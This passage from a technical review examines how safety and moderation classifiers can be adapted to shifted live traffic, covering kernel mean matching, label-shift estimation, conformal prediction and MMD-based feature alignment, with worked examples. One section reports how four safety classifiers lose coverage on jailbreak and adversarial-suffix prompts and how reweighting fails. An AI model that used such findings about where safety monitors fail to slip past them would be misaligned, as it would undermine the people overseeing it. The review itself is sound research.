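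Huang and colleagues nevertheless found that the method helped when they biased the breast cancer sample by diagnosis. This is probably because the measurements in that dataset almost determine the diagnosis, so weighting by measurements is nearly the same as weighting by class. The same is not true of borderline moderation cases, because their features do not determine the label so closely.

Even where covariate shift holds, rare harms require a lot of data. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (2012) studies how accurately the method can estimate the average label in unlabelled data, which for a safety classifier is the prevalence. The accuracy depends on the kernel and on how smoothly the label probability varies with the input. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) summarises the result as requiring on the order of (MB/e)² labelled examples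 and (M/e)² live ones for an error of at most e, where M grows with the complexity of the function to be learned. With M = 1 and B = 1.8, an error of 0.1 percentage points would take about three million labelled examples, up to a constant. At a prevalence of 0.45%, that error is more than a fifth of the prevalence.

### Weighting by class

Under label shift, the correct weight depends only on the label. If p is the harmful share of the training data and q is the harmful share of live traffic, each harmful example gets a weight of q/p and each harmless one gets (1 − q)/(1 − p). The operator knows p but has to estimate q.

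Kernel mean embeddings offer a way to do so. Write μ₁ for the mean embedding of the harmful training texts, μ₀ for that of the harmless ones and μ_Q for that of the traffic. If the classes have kept their distributions, then

μ_Q = q μ₁ + (1 − q) μ₀

and the operator looks for the q that makes the right-hand side match the left as closely as possible. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), where label shift is called target shift, uses this kind of matching to find the class weights for retraining. Iyer, Nath and Sarawagi (2014), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Class Ratio Estimation*, use it to estimate the class shares themselves. They prove that under mild conditions the estimate converges to the true shares as the samples grow, and they also propose a way to choose the kernel.

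For two classes, the best match has a closed form:

estimate of q = ⟨μ_Q − μ₀, μ₁ − μ₀⟩ / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

This is the position of the traffic mean along the line from the harmless mean (0) to the harmful mean (1). Results outside that range are set to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when each text is reduced to a single number, such as the classifier's score. Say harmful training texts score 0.8 on average, harmless ones 0.1 and live traffic 0.114. The estimated prevalence is

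(0.114 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 2%

Now suppose that prevalence really is 2%, but a conditional shift has raised the average score of harmless live texts by 0.02, to 0.12, perhaps because a war is in the news. The traffic mean becomes 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.1336, and the same formula gives an estimate of 4.8%, more than double the true prevalence.

The error is roughly the drift divided by the distance between the class means, here 2.8 percentage points, and it hardly depends on the true prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.45%, the same drift would give an estimate of 3.3%, about seven times too high. More traffic doesn't reduce this error. If live scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the sampling error with 10,000 live texts is already only about 0.3 points, a tenth of the error from drift.

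An operator whose classifier produces accurate probabilities can skip retraining and put the estimate of q directly into Bayes' rule. Any error in the estimate then affects every score. If the estimate is 4.8% and the true value is 2%, the odds that a text is harmful come out 2.5 times too high.

### Using the classifier's own error rates

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate class shares without a kernel. They start from the confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect decisions on labelled data held back from training. With two classes, the share of live texts that the classifier flags should be

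flagged share = q × recall + (1 − q) × false positive rate

and solving for q gives

q = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the formula from the previous example, with the score replaced by 1 if the classifier flags the text and 0 if it doesn't. The method needs no bandwidth and works with any classifier whose recall differs from its false positive rate, even if its scores are badly calibrated. But it depends just as much on the label shift assumption, since both rates must be the same in live traffic as on the held-back data.

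The formula gives a negative prevalence for Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector because the detector's false positive rate was lower on chatbot logs than on Reddit posts. The detector had a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 1.8% on the Reddit posts, and it flagged 0.53% of the logs. The estimated prevalence is therefore (0.53 − 1.8) / (96 − 1.8), or −1.3%, while the true figure was 0.45%. An operator who rounded the estimate up to zero and weighted by class would remove every harmful example from the training set.

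A negative prevalence estimate shows that something is wrong, but often there is no such sign, because any flagged share between the false positive rate and the recall fits some prevalence exactly. Matching whole embeddings gives a somewhat better check. If the classes have changed, the traffic mean may lie off the line between the two class means, and then no mixture will match it. Any distance left after the best match, beyond what sampling noise explains, is evidence against label shift. But if harmless texts drift along that line towards the harmful ones, no such distance remains and the prevalence estimate rises.

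### Density ratios on four safety classifiers

Leong tested reweighting directly on safety classifiers, using logistic regression instead of kernel mean matching to estimate the weights. Leong then used the weights to correct a measure of uncertainty rather than to retrain the classifier.

The technique is conformal prediction, which gives each text a set of possible labels. For each labelled calibration example, which the classifier did not train on, it calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It then sets a threshold so that about 90% of these values are at or below it. The set for a new text contains every label whose value, calculated the same way, is at or below the threshold. Leong's system abstains if both labels or neither qualify. Coverage, the share of texts whose correct label is in the set, is at least 90% on average when calibration and live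 texts come from the same distribution. Under covariate shift, weighting the calibration examples by Q(x)/P(x) restores this guarantee if the weights are exact.

After an alarm from the shift monitor, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell calibration embeddings from live ones. Leong used the odds that a text was live as its density ratio, limited to the range 0.1 to 10. The results below are for a switch from ordinary harmless prompts to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from public collections. Effective sample sizes are out of 300, and gains in coverage are in percentage points.

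| Classifier | Dimensions | Effective sample size | Gain | Effective sample size at 32 dimensions | Gain at 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 768 | 88 | 16 | not reported | not reported |
| Text-Moderation | 768 | 300 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4,096 | 300 | 2 | 20 | 33 |
| ShieldGemma | 3,584 | 300 | 7.5 | 85 | 20.5 |

The effective sample size of 300 out of 300 was a sign that the reweighting had failed, although it looks ideal. For three of the four classifiers, the logistic regression separated the two sets of embeddings perfectly. It assigned every calibration text a near-zero probability of being live, so every weight was set to the floor of 0.1, and equal weights make no correction. The same happened for these three classifiers with paraphrased prompts and with prompts that carried an adversarial suffix, a string of characters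 optimised to fool a classifier. The small remaining gains come at least partly from Leong's formula, which gives the new text a fixed weight of 1. Because the calibration texts have weights of only 0.1, this raises the threshold slightly.

With a few hundred texts in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can often separate two samples by chance, so perfect separation does not require a large shift. Leong checked this by randomly splitting Text-Moderation's unshifted embeddings into a pretend source and a pretend target. The regression still classified 94% of its training texts correctly, but it did no better than guessing on held-out texts. The effective sample size fell to 147, with 30% of the weights at the floor. The DeBERTa classifier, which has the same architecture and number of dimensions as Text-Moderation, did not collapse in this test, so dimension alone cannot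 explain the collapse. Leong did not run the test on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, stopped the weights from collapsing for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Coverage on the jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. Leong measured this recovery only on the jailbreak prompts.

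The coverage figures are weaker evidence of adaptation than their size suggests. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the examples after the shift were harmful, so the harmful share jumped from 0 to 100%. This is more than covariate shift, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones. Coverage also rises as the threshold loosens, because more sets contain both labels. A system that put both labels in every set would reach 100% coverage but abstain on everything, and Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both. Leong describes the weights as a heuristic with no guarantee, partly because their size is limited and they are not corrected for unequal sample sizes. The collapse of the weights does not depend on these choices of labels and thresholds.

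### Would kernel mean matching have avoided the collapse?

Kernel mean matching can also end up with uniform weights, though not in quite the same way, because it doesn't train a classifier to separate the datasets. If the bandwidth is too small, the similarities between different texts are close to zero, and the quadratic programme reduces to minimising Σ βᵢ², which makes all the weights equal. If the bandwidth is very large, almost any weights fit.

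The error bound in *KMM-CP* helps to diagnose both problems. Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that the gap between actual and intended coverage is, with high probability, at most

C × MMD(weighted calibration texts, live texts) + approximation error + c / √(effective sample size)

where C reflects how complex the relation between texts and scores is, and c is about 6 at 95% confidence. The last term alone is 0.36 for an effective sample size of 300, so the bound is too loose to be useful as a number at that scale. Its form still shows why effective sample size is misleading alone. Uniform weights make the last term as small as possible but leave the MMD where it was. An operator should therefore look at both, and compute the MMD with a kernel that can detect the shift in the first place.

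The same paper compares kernel mean matching with logistic weights on five sets of drug molecules. Kernel mean matching brought actual coverage closer to the intended level on four of them. On molecules tested against HIV, the average gap between actual and intended coverage was 8.7 percentage points with kernel mean matching and 29.7 with logistic weights. On the hardest dataset, which concerns whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier, the average gap with kernel mean matching was still 31.9 points. Leaving out the half of the molecules with the poorest match reduced that to 21.3. These tests used embeddings with 64 dimensions, while the safety classifiers in Leong's study have 12 to 64 times as many.

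## Can the representation be trained so that both datasets look alike?

An operator can change the embeddings until training texts and live texts have similar features, instead of reweighting the labelled examples. Marginal alignment does this for all the training data and live traffic at once, ignoring labels. Researchers developed most of these methods on images.

### Transfer component analysis

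*Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis* (Pan, Tsang and colleagues, 2011) builds new features from kernel values so that their distributions are similar in both datasets. It assumes that these features then also relate to the label in the same way in both, which nobody can check without live labels.

Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all the texts, training and live together. Each column of a matrix W combines these values into one new feature, and transfer component analysis chooses W to

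minimise tr(Wᵀ K L K W) + μ tr(Wᵀ W), subject to Wᵀ K H K W = I

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. L holds the weights from the MMD formula: 1/m² for two training texts, 1/n² for two live texts and −1/mn for one of each. The first term is therefore the squared distance between the two datasets' average new features. The second term keeps the weights in W small. H subtracts the mean, so the constraint fixes the variance of every new feature. The best W consists of the leading eigenvectors of (KLK + μI)⁻¹KHK, which standard software can compute directly.

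Pan and colleagues illustrate the need for the variance constraint with two-dimensional data. One coordinate separates the classes, and the other is noise that hardly differs between the datasets. A method that only matched the distributions kept the noise coordinate, and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 82% to 60%. Transfer component analysis raised it to 86%. In another example, transfer component analysis merged the classes, and accuracy fell from 69% to 56%. Using the training labels to choose the features raised it to 79%. But when the classes separated along different directions in the two datasets, using the labels lowered accuracy from 90% to 68%.

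### Deep adaptation networks

A neural network can learn its features and its classifier together. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, added an MMD term to the training loss of an image network, comparing the two datasets' average features in one added layer. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, extended this to several layers and kernels. Their loss is

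(1/m) Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σ MMD²(training features, live features)

where the first sum runs over labelled examples and the second over the aligned layers. The number λ sets how much matching the datasets counts relative to classifying the training data correctly.

Long and colleagues started from AlexNet, an eight-layer image network already trained on a large collection of photographs. They froze the first three layers, which respond to general patterns such as edges, and fine-tuned the next two without alignment. They aligned the last three because late layers depend most on the particular dataset and task.

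A single kernel bandwidth can easily be wrong, so Long and colleagues combined 33 Gaussian kernels, the widest with a σ 256 times that of the narrowest. Wide kernels mainly detect differences in averages, and narrow ones detect finer differences in shape. The researchers chose non-negative kernel weights, summing to 1, that make MMD² as large as possible relative to the noise in its estimate. The network therefore reduces the difference between the datasets while the kernel weights keep that difference as detectable as possible.

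They chose λ using held-out training examples and unlabelled target examples. They looked for a value that gave low error on the training task and high error for a second classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart. In two image tasks, target accuracy rose and then fell as λ increased from 0.1 to 2.

Alignment improved accuracy modestly. On photographs of 31 kinds of office object, fine-tuning without alignment averaged 70.1%, Tzeng and colleagues' method 70.6% and the deep adaptation network 72.9%. The deep adaptation network averaged 71.5% with a single kernel and about 71% with a single aligned layer. It beat the unaligned network by 6.9 percentage points on one of the six tasks, but did no better on an easy one where the unaligned network already scored 99%.

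### One training step

Each step passes a batch of labelled training texts and a batch of live texts through the same network. The classification loss uses only the training texts, while the MMD term uses the features of both batches at each aligned layer. The optimiser then moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the combined loss.

To save computation, Long and colleagues use the linear-time estimate of MMD², which takes examples in groups of four, two from each dataset:

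g = k(x₁, x₂) + k(z₁, z₂) − k(x₁, z₂) − k(x₂, z₁)

Here x and z are the features of training and live texts. The estimate is noisy, but this matters less in training than in detection because the noise averages out over many steps.

In the earlier example, with training texts at 0 and 1, live texts at 2 and 3 and σ = 1, g = 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.011 − 0.607 = 0.60. If the four features could move freely, one gradient step of size 0.1 on the MMD term would put the training texts at −0.06 and 1.12 and the live texts at 1.88 and 3.06, and g would fall to 0.24. The two middle texts move towards each other, but the outer two move away from the other dataset, because g also falls when texts from the same dataset become less similar. The distance between the averages shrinks only from 2 to 1.94, while the distance between texts within each dataset grows from 1 to 1.18.

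### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment replaces the kernel with a classifier. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), a domain classifier learns to tell from the features which dataset an example comes from. Its gradient changes sign before reaching the feature layers, so the features change to make the datasets harder to tell apart. The method needs the same data as MMD alignment, but the domain classifier can learn which differences to look for, whereas MMD is limited by its kernels. However, the feature layers and the domain classifier train against each other, and if the classifier separates the datasets almost perfectly at the start, its gradient can nearly vanish. Ganin and colleagues point to a substitute loss that avoids this. The problem could well arise in moderation, where perfect separation also made Leong's weights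 collapse. Gaussian MMD has a similar weakness because it levels off at large distances.

### Fitting alignment to a safety classifier

The design that needs the least compute leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network, or head, on its embeddings. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a first layer of 256 units has about a million weights, compared with billions in the language model. The operator applies the classification loss to the head's output and the MMD term to its 256 features. Zhang and Davison (2021) trained small layers this way on precomputed image features in *Efficient Pre-trained Features and Recurrent Pseudo-Labeling in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They note that this is much faster than fine-tuning the network that produced the features, but usually less accurate.

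Zhang and Davison compared 17 pretrained networks and picked the one with the smallest distance between the datasets' average features. Tzeng and colleagues similarly used MMD to decide where to put their added layer and how wide to make it. For a safety classifier, this could help choose which layer of a language model to take embeddings from. But the distance is a poor guide by itself, because a layer that gave all texts nearly the same embedding would be chosen.

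At the other extreme, the operator fine-tunes the whole encoder, the part of the model that turns text into features. *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2018) did this for product reviews with a small text network. It compared only the average features of each batch, without a kernel, and this worked about as well as MMD on that task.

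Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a pretrained language model. In *UDAPTER*, Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) train adapters to classify the labelled examples and reduce the distance between the datasets at the same time. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adapter* (2021) describes a way to use live text without measuring that distance. Its adapters first learn to fill in hidden words in text from both datasets, and then learn the task from the labelled examples.

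| Design | Trainable part | Training data needed | Live data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on frozen embeddings | Small network on top | Embeddings and labels | Embeddings, computed once |
| Adapters | Small layers inside the language model | Texts and labels | Texts, throughout training |
| Full fine-tuning | Whole encoder | Texts and labels | Texts, throughout training |

None of these designs needs live labels. The frozen design is more practical where retention is limited, because the operator can delete the live texts after computing their embeddings. The privacy terms may not allow even this, since the embeddings still come from customers' prompts.

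The image recipe needs to change when harmful texts are much rarer in live traffic than in the training data. Long and colleagues align the output layer too, which is reasonable if each category is about equally common in both datasets. But if half of a safety classifier's training texts are harmful, a perfect match at the output would mean flagging about half of all live traffic. The operator can reduce this effect by drawing the training texts for the MMD term at the estimated live prevalence, while keeping balanced batches for the classification loss. That estimate can be badly wrong, however, as the self-harm detector's negative prevalence estimate showed. And at a prevalence of 0.45%, 56% of live batches of 128 texts would contain no harmful text for the MMD term to align.

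### Why lower MMD can blur the classes

The training step above pushed texts from the same dataset apart. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, explain this side effect by splitting MMD into two parts. With m training texts and n live texts,

‖difference between average features‖² = (1/m + 1/n) × (total scatter − scatter within datasets)

Total scatter is the sum of each text's squared distance from the overall average. Scatter within datasets is the same sum, but with each text measured from its own dataset's average. For the texts at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the total scatter is 5 and the scatter within datasets is 1, so the difference is 4. The factor in front is ½ + ½ = 1, so the result is also 4, which is the square of the distance between the two datasets' averages.

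Wang and colleagues state the formula for each class and treat a whole dataset as the special case of a single class. They average linearly projected features, but the same algebra holds for kernel features.

MMD can therefore fall either because the total scatter shrinks or because the scatter within datasets grows. In methods that fix the total variance, such as transfer component analysis, it can fall only because the scatter within datasets grows. When the datasets are matched class by class, the scatter that grows is within each class. Total variance is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between them, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the classes spread out, move closer together and overlap.

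The formula allows this outcome but does not imply it. Take two datasets of equal size and a feature whose total variance is fixed at 1. If the datasets' averages are 1 apart, the variance within datasets is 0.75. If alignment makes the averages equal, it rises to 1. The extra 0.25 may be random spread within each class, which makes the classes harder to separate, or a wider gap between harmful and harmless texts, which makes them easier to separate. Marginal MMD is equally low in both cases. The classification loss favours the wider gap, but it is computed only on training texts.

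One of Wang and colleagues' remedies is to minimise

total scatter + β × scatter within datasets

for each class, with β between −1 and 1. At β = −1 this is ordinary MMD, at 0 the push to spread out disappears, and above 0 the method draws each class together. Their other remedy adds a reward for distance between classes. On image benchmarks, the two remedies averaged 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points above the best competing method. Wang and colleagues searched for the best setting in each case, however, and an operator without live labels would have a harder time finding it. Both remedies also need a class for every live example, which the method has to guess.

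### Constant features and misplaced texts

A network can reduce MMD to zero by giving every text the same features, but the classifier then has to give every text the same score. On a balanced training set, the best such score is 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 per text. The classification loss normally prevents this solution, but not if λ is too large. Suppose a useful classifier has a classification loss of 0.10 and its features have an MMD² of 0.5. With λ = 1, its total loss is 0.60, which is lower than 0.69. With λ = 2, its total loss is 1.10, so constant features give the lower total. If only 5% of the training texts are harmful, constant features give a loss of just 0.20, so a smaller λ is enough to make their total lower.

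Tzeng and colleagues, who used λ = 0.25, warn of a milder version in which a large λ leaves all points too close together. With a fixed bandwidth, training can also lower MMD by shrinking the features without aligning the datasets. Dividing all four positions in the running example by ten reduces the unbiased MMD² from 0.77 to 0.03. The datasets are as easy to separate as before, and the output layer can undo the change by multiplying its weights by ten. Resetting the bandwidth to the median distance before measuring MMD makes the difference measurable again.

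The classification loss gives even less protection against live texts that land in the wrong class. It separates harmful from harmless training texts, but doesn't determine where live texts go. In the extreme case, harmful live texts could land among harmless training texts, and harmless ones among harmful, while both terms of the loss were at their minimum. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that in adversarial alignment, a flexible enough network can rearrange the target data arbitrarily to match the training features if the datasets don't overlap. Its experiments confirm that, when the aligned layer is deep enough, a low training error and a small distance between datasets don't ensure accuracy on the target. The same argument applies to MMD. A small head on frozen embeddings has less freedom to rearrange texts, which probably lowers the risk.

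When harms are rare, a much smaller rearrangement could make the classifier miss all of them. Suppose the operator draws training texts for the MMD term at the correct prevalence of 0.45%, and harmless live texts match harmless training texts exactly. If every harmful live text landed among the harmless ones, MMD would be at most 0.0045 × √2, or 0.0064. The square of that is 0.00004, so with λ = 1 the MMD term would add at most about 0.00004 to the training loss, even though the classifier was missing all the harmful traffic.

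## How are harmful and harmless classes aligned when the traffic has no labels?

Conditional alignment is meant to prevent harmful live texts from being aligned with harmless training texts. It compares live texts with training texts of the same class, harmful or harmless. Because live texts have no labels, the method uses the classifier's predictions, called pseudo-labels.

### Two clusters matched the wrong way round

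Suppose one feature measures how alarming a text sounds. In the training data, half of the texts are harmless and score 0, and the other half are harmful and score 4. The classifier flags everything above 2. Half of the live texts are also harmful, but these are messages from drug sellers who use mild code words, and they score 1. The harmless live texts discuss a drug scandal in the news and score 3.

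If training moves the live texts at 1 to the training texts at 0, and the live texts at 3 to the training texts at 4, the two datasets become identical and MMD is zero. But this puts the harmful live texts in the same place as the harmless training texts, and vice versa, so the classifier gets every live text wrong. The correct match, from 1 to 4 and from 3 to 0, also gives an MMD of zero. Training favours the wrong match because the live texts start closer to it. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the pull on a live text at 1 is about 18 times as strong towards 0 as towards 4.

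If the operator had true labels for the live texts, computing MMD for each class would reveal the mistake. After the wrong match, harmful live texts are at 0 and harmful training texts are at 4, so the squared MMD for that class is close to its maximum of 2. But the operator has only the classifier's guesses, and this classifier labels the texts at 1 harmless and the texts at 3 harmful. Aligning the classes by those guesses produces the same wrong match, so conditional alignment needs initial guesses that are mostly right.

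Unequal class sizes create a similar risk in moderation, where the harmful class is the small one. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) warns that overall MMD may align examples from small classes with examples from larger ones.

### Joint distribution adaptation

Long and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer Feature Learning with Joint Distribution Adaptation*, combined the overall comparison with a comparison for each class. They developed the method for images. For a safety classifier, it would work as follows:

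1. Train a classifier on the labelled texts.
2. Use it to guess a label for every live text.
3. Compute the squared MMD between all training texts and all live texts, between the harmful training texts and the live texts guessed harmful, and between the harmless training texts and the live texts guessed harmless.
4. Update the features to lower the sum of the three.
5. Retrain the classifier on the new features, guess again, and repeat until the guesses settle.

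The sum in step 4 is

‖average of φ(x) − average of φ(z)‖² + Σ ‖average of φ(x) in class c − average of φ(z) guessed as c‖²

where x stands for training texts, z for live texts, and the sum runs over the two classes. The method builds on transfer component analysis and keeps its constraint on the variance of the new features. It adds one matrix of MMD weights per class to the matrix L, so each update is still an eigenvector problem.

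A small example shows one round. The training set again has equal numbers of harmless texts, which average 0, and harmful texts, which average 4, and the classifier flags everything above 2. Of ten live texts, eight are harmless, with seven at 1.4 and one at 2.2, and two are harmful, both at 5.5. Each class's average is therefore 1.5 higher than in training, and the harmful share has fallen from 50% to 20%. To keep the arithmetic short, the kernel is the inner product, so MMD compares only averages, and the only possible update adds the same number to every live text.

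The classifier flags the two harmful texts and, wrongly, the text at 2.2. The first round then gives:

| | Training average | Live average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 2 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Harmless (guessed, if live) | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Harmful (guessed, if live) | 4 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

The sum of squared gaps is smallest when every live text moves by the average gap, −0.7. The text at 2.2 drops to 1.5 and the classifier stops flagging it, so all ten guesses are now right. In the second round the gaps are 0.4, −0.8 and −0.8, so the live texts move down by another 0.4. The guesses stay the same and the procedure stops.

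The sum of squared gaps rose from 0.74 after the first update, when one guess was wrong, to 0.96 after the second, when all the guesses were right. A lower sum therefore does not necessarily mean better alignment when the sums are computed from different guesses.

### Correcting for different class shares

The live texts in the example moved by 1.1 instead of 1.5 because of the overall comparison. Half of the training texts are harmful but only a fifth of the live ones are, so the overall averages would differ even if each class matched perfectly, and the method would try to remove that difference.

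*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for systems that count people or cells in images, using the Jensen–Shannon distance instead of MMD. Once each class matches perfectly across the two datasets, the remaining distance between the datasets is at most the distance between their class shares, and equals it if the features reveal the class. With MMD, as under pure label shift, the remaining distance is |p − q| times the distance between the harmful and harmless classes, where p and q are the harmful shares in training and live traffic. To reduce this distance to zero, an operator has to move some texts towards the wrong class.

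Yan, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Mind the Class Weight Bias*, remove the conflict by reweighting the training classes inside the MMD term:

weighted MMD² = ‖ Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ) / Σ αᵢ − (1/n) Σ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

The weights αᵢ are the class weights that correct for label shift, q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p), but here they apply only to the alignment term, not to the loss on the labelled examples. In the example, harmful training texts get a weight of 0.4 and harmless ones 1.6. The weighted training average is 0.8, so the overall gap is 0.8 − 2.3 = −1.5, the same as the gap in each class. Closing the overall gap therefore moves the live texts in both classes by the right amount.

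Since q is unknown, Yan and colleagues start with equal weights, then in each round count the guessed labels and recompute the weights from the counts. They tested this on photographs of aeroplanes and motorbikes, with equal shares in training and increasingly unequal shares in the target. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell substantially with ordinary MMD and less with weighted MMD.

On another image benchmark, with ten categories, ordinary MMD averaged 87.3% accuracy and the weighted version averaged 89.2%. The weighted version reached 89.8% when it used the true class shares instead of estimates. The weighted network also trains on its own guessed labels, which may account for part of its gain over ordinary MMD.

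Counting the classifier's guesses is a less reliable way to estimate prevalence when harm is rare. With the recall and false positive rate that the self-harm detector had on Reddit, the estimate would be 2.2% when the true prevalence was 0.45%.

### What "conditional" and "joint" refer to

Papers use similar names for three different things. The class terms in joint distribution adaptation compare P(x | y) with Q(x | y), the distributions of texts within each class. *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) calls this comparison conditional MMD, or CMMD.

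A conditional embedding operator represents how the distribution of one variable depends on another. Song, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Conditional Distributions with Applications to Dynamical Systems*, define it as

U = C_yx C_xx⁻¹

where C_yx is the covariance between the kernel features of y and x, and C_xx is the covariance of the kernel features of x with themselves. This has the same form as the slope in linear regression, covariance divided by variance. Applied to the features of a particular x, the operator returns the kernel mean embedding of y given that x. The estimate from m examples is a weighted average,

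embedding of y given x ≈ Σ βᵢ(x) φ(yᵢ)

in which the weights βᵢ depend on how x compares with each xᵢ, instead of all being 1/m.

For a text x with label y, the operator describes P(y | x), the distribution that changes under concept shift. If it conditions on the label instead, it essentially groups the texts by label and returns class averages like those in per-class MMD. Song and colleagues used the operators to track the state of changing systems, not to adapt classifiers.

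They also show that conditional embeddings are harder to estimate than ordinary ones. With the best choice of smoothing, the error bound for m examples shrinks only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary embedding.

Guessed labels cannot be used to compare P(y | x) with Q(y | x). The classifier computes each guess from the text, so an operator estimated from live texts and their guesses would only reproduce the classifier's rule. If a platform starts banning extreme dieting tips, the classifier keeps guessing that they are harmless, so the comparison shows no change.

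Joint MMD compares combinations of features and predictions. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, multiply the kernels of several network layers, including the output layer:

k(text 1, text 2) = k₁(features 1, features 2) × k₂(prediction 1, prediction 2)

The similarity of two texts' features is multiplied by the similarity of their predictions, so the texts count as similar only if both are similar. If the features have a similarity of 0.6 and the predictions 0.1, the product is 0.06. As a result, training texts mostly attract live texts that have similar predictions. The earlier deep adaptation network added up a separate MMD for each layer, so it could match features and predictions without matching which features occur with which predictions.

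Long and colleagues use the joint distribution of these layers as a substitute for the joint distribution of inputs and true labels. The substitute is weaker because the same network computes the prediction from the features in both datasets, so if the features match exactly, their combinations with the predictions match too. In the example with the drug sellers, the wrong match brings both ordinary and joint MMD to zero. Joint MMD can influence which match training reaches, but a value of zero does not show that live texts have been matched to the right class.

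### Soft guesses and rare harms

Joint distribution adaptation assigns each live text to one class, even if the classifier is almost undecided. Zhu and colleagues use soft pseudo-labels instead, which divide a text between the classes according to the predicted probabilities. If the classifier gives live text j a probability sⱼ of being harmful, the text gets the weight

sⱼ / Σ sⱼ

in the harmful average and (1 − sⱼ) / Σ (1 − sⱼ) in the harmless one. Local MMD is the average over the classes of the squared distance between the training average and this weighted live average. A text with a score of 0.5 affects both classes, so a wrong guess does less damage than if the text counted fully towards one of them. During training, Zhu and colleagues gradually raise the weight of the alignment term from 0 to 1, because the network's features are noisy at first.

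In a comparison on photographs of 31 kinds of office object, accuracy averaged 76.1% without alignment, 81.3% with a separate MMD for the whole of each layer, 84.3% with joint MMD and 88.4% with local MMD. The comparison used a newer network than the earlier deep adaptation experiments.

However, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls. When the network trained on computer-generated images of 12 kinds of object and then classified real photographs, local MMD raised average accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, but accuracy on cars fell from 91.7% without alignment to 62.4% with it.

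Soft pseudo-labels work poorly when harm is rare, because many low scores on harmless texts can outweigh a high score on a harmful one. In a batch of 128 live texts, one harmful text might score 0.9 and the 127 harmless texts 0.02 each. The scores add up to 3.44, so the harmful text has only 26% of the weight in the live "harmful" average, and harmless texts have the other 74%. Local MMD would pull this mixture towards the harmful training texts. With hard guesses, the average would contain only the harmful text.

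The weights in each class always add up to 1, so a batch with no harmful text still produces a "harmful" average, made up entirely of harmless texts. Computing the averages over many batches would help, but many small scores could still outweigh a few large ones.

### A 2026 version for time series

Ott and Mutschler (2026), in *CPDA*, adapt classifiers of time series, such as readings from motion sensors. They also compute an MMD for each class with soft pseudo-labels, but weight each class by its estimated share of the target data:

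Σ (estimated share of class c) × MMD² for class c

Local MMD gives every class the same weight. Weighting each class by its share of the data would reduce the damage from a poor estimate of the harmful class's average, but it would also nearly eliminate alignment for that class. At a prevalence of 0.45%, the harmful class would receive less than half a percent of the total weight.

The new method's kernel combines four descriptions of a time series: its average features, their order in time, their frequencies and the way successive changes interact. On one activity-recognition benchmark, a standard convolutional network reached 63.9% accuracy with overall kernel MMD, 78.0% with local MMD and 81.8% with the new method. The new kernel may have contributed as much to the gain over local MMD as the class weights did. The new method was the most accurate in five of the nine combinations of three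 main datasets and three networks.

Local MMD was less stable in these tests. On a gesture-recognition dataset it reached 91.9% accuracy with one network and only 13.1% with another.

Ott and Mutschler include an optional term that discourages the classifier from putting every example in one class. It rewards confident predictions for individual examples and a variety of predicted classes across the dataset. With two classes, the variety reward is largest when the classifier puts half of the examples in each, so on traffic with very little harmful content the term would encourage false alarms. They tested the method on 13 time-series datasets but not on a safety classifier.

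### Harms that are missing from the training data

All the methods above assume that live traffic contains the same classes as the training data. A new kind of harm can break this assumption. If a classifier has a separate output for each category of harm, as OpenAI's 2022 model does, the new harm has no output of its own. If the classifier has a single harmful class, the new harm belongs in that class, but conditional alignment will match the new texts with known harms only if the classifier already labels the new texts harmful. Otherwise it aligns them with the harmless training texts.

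*Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) aligns only the examples that seem to belong to known classes. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by boundaries, first scores each target example for every known class. If the highest score is below a threshold, the example goes into an "unknown" class. The method then aligns a small share of the remaining examples, giving priority to confident guesses, and includes more in each of up to 20 rounds while updating the labels.

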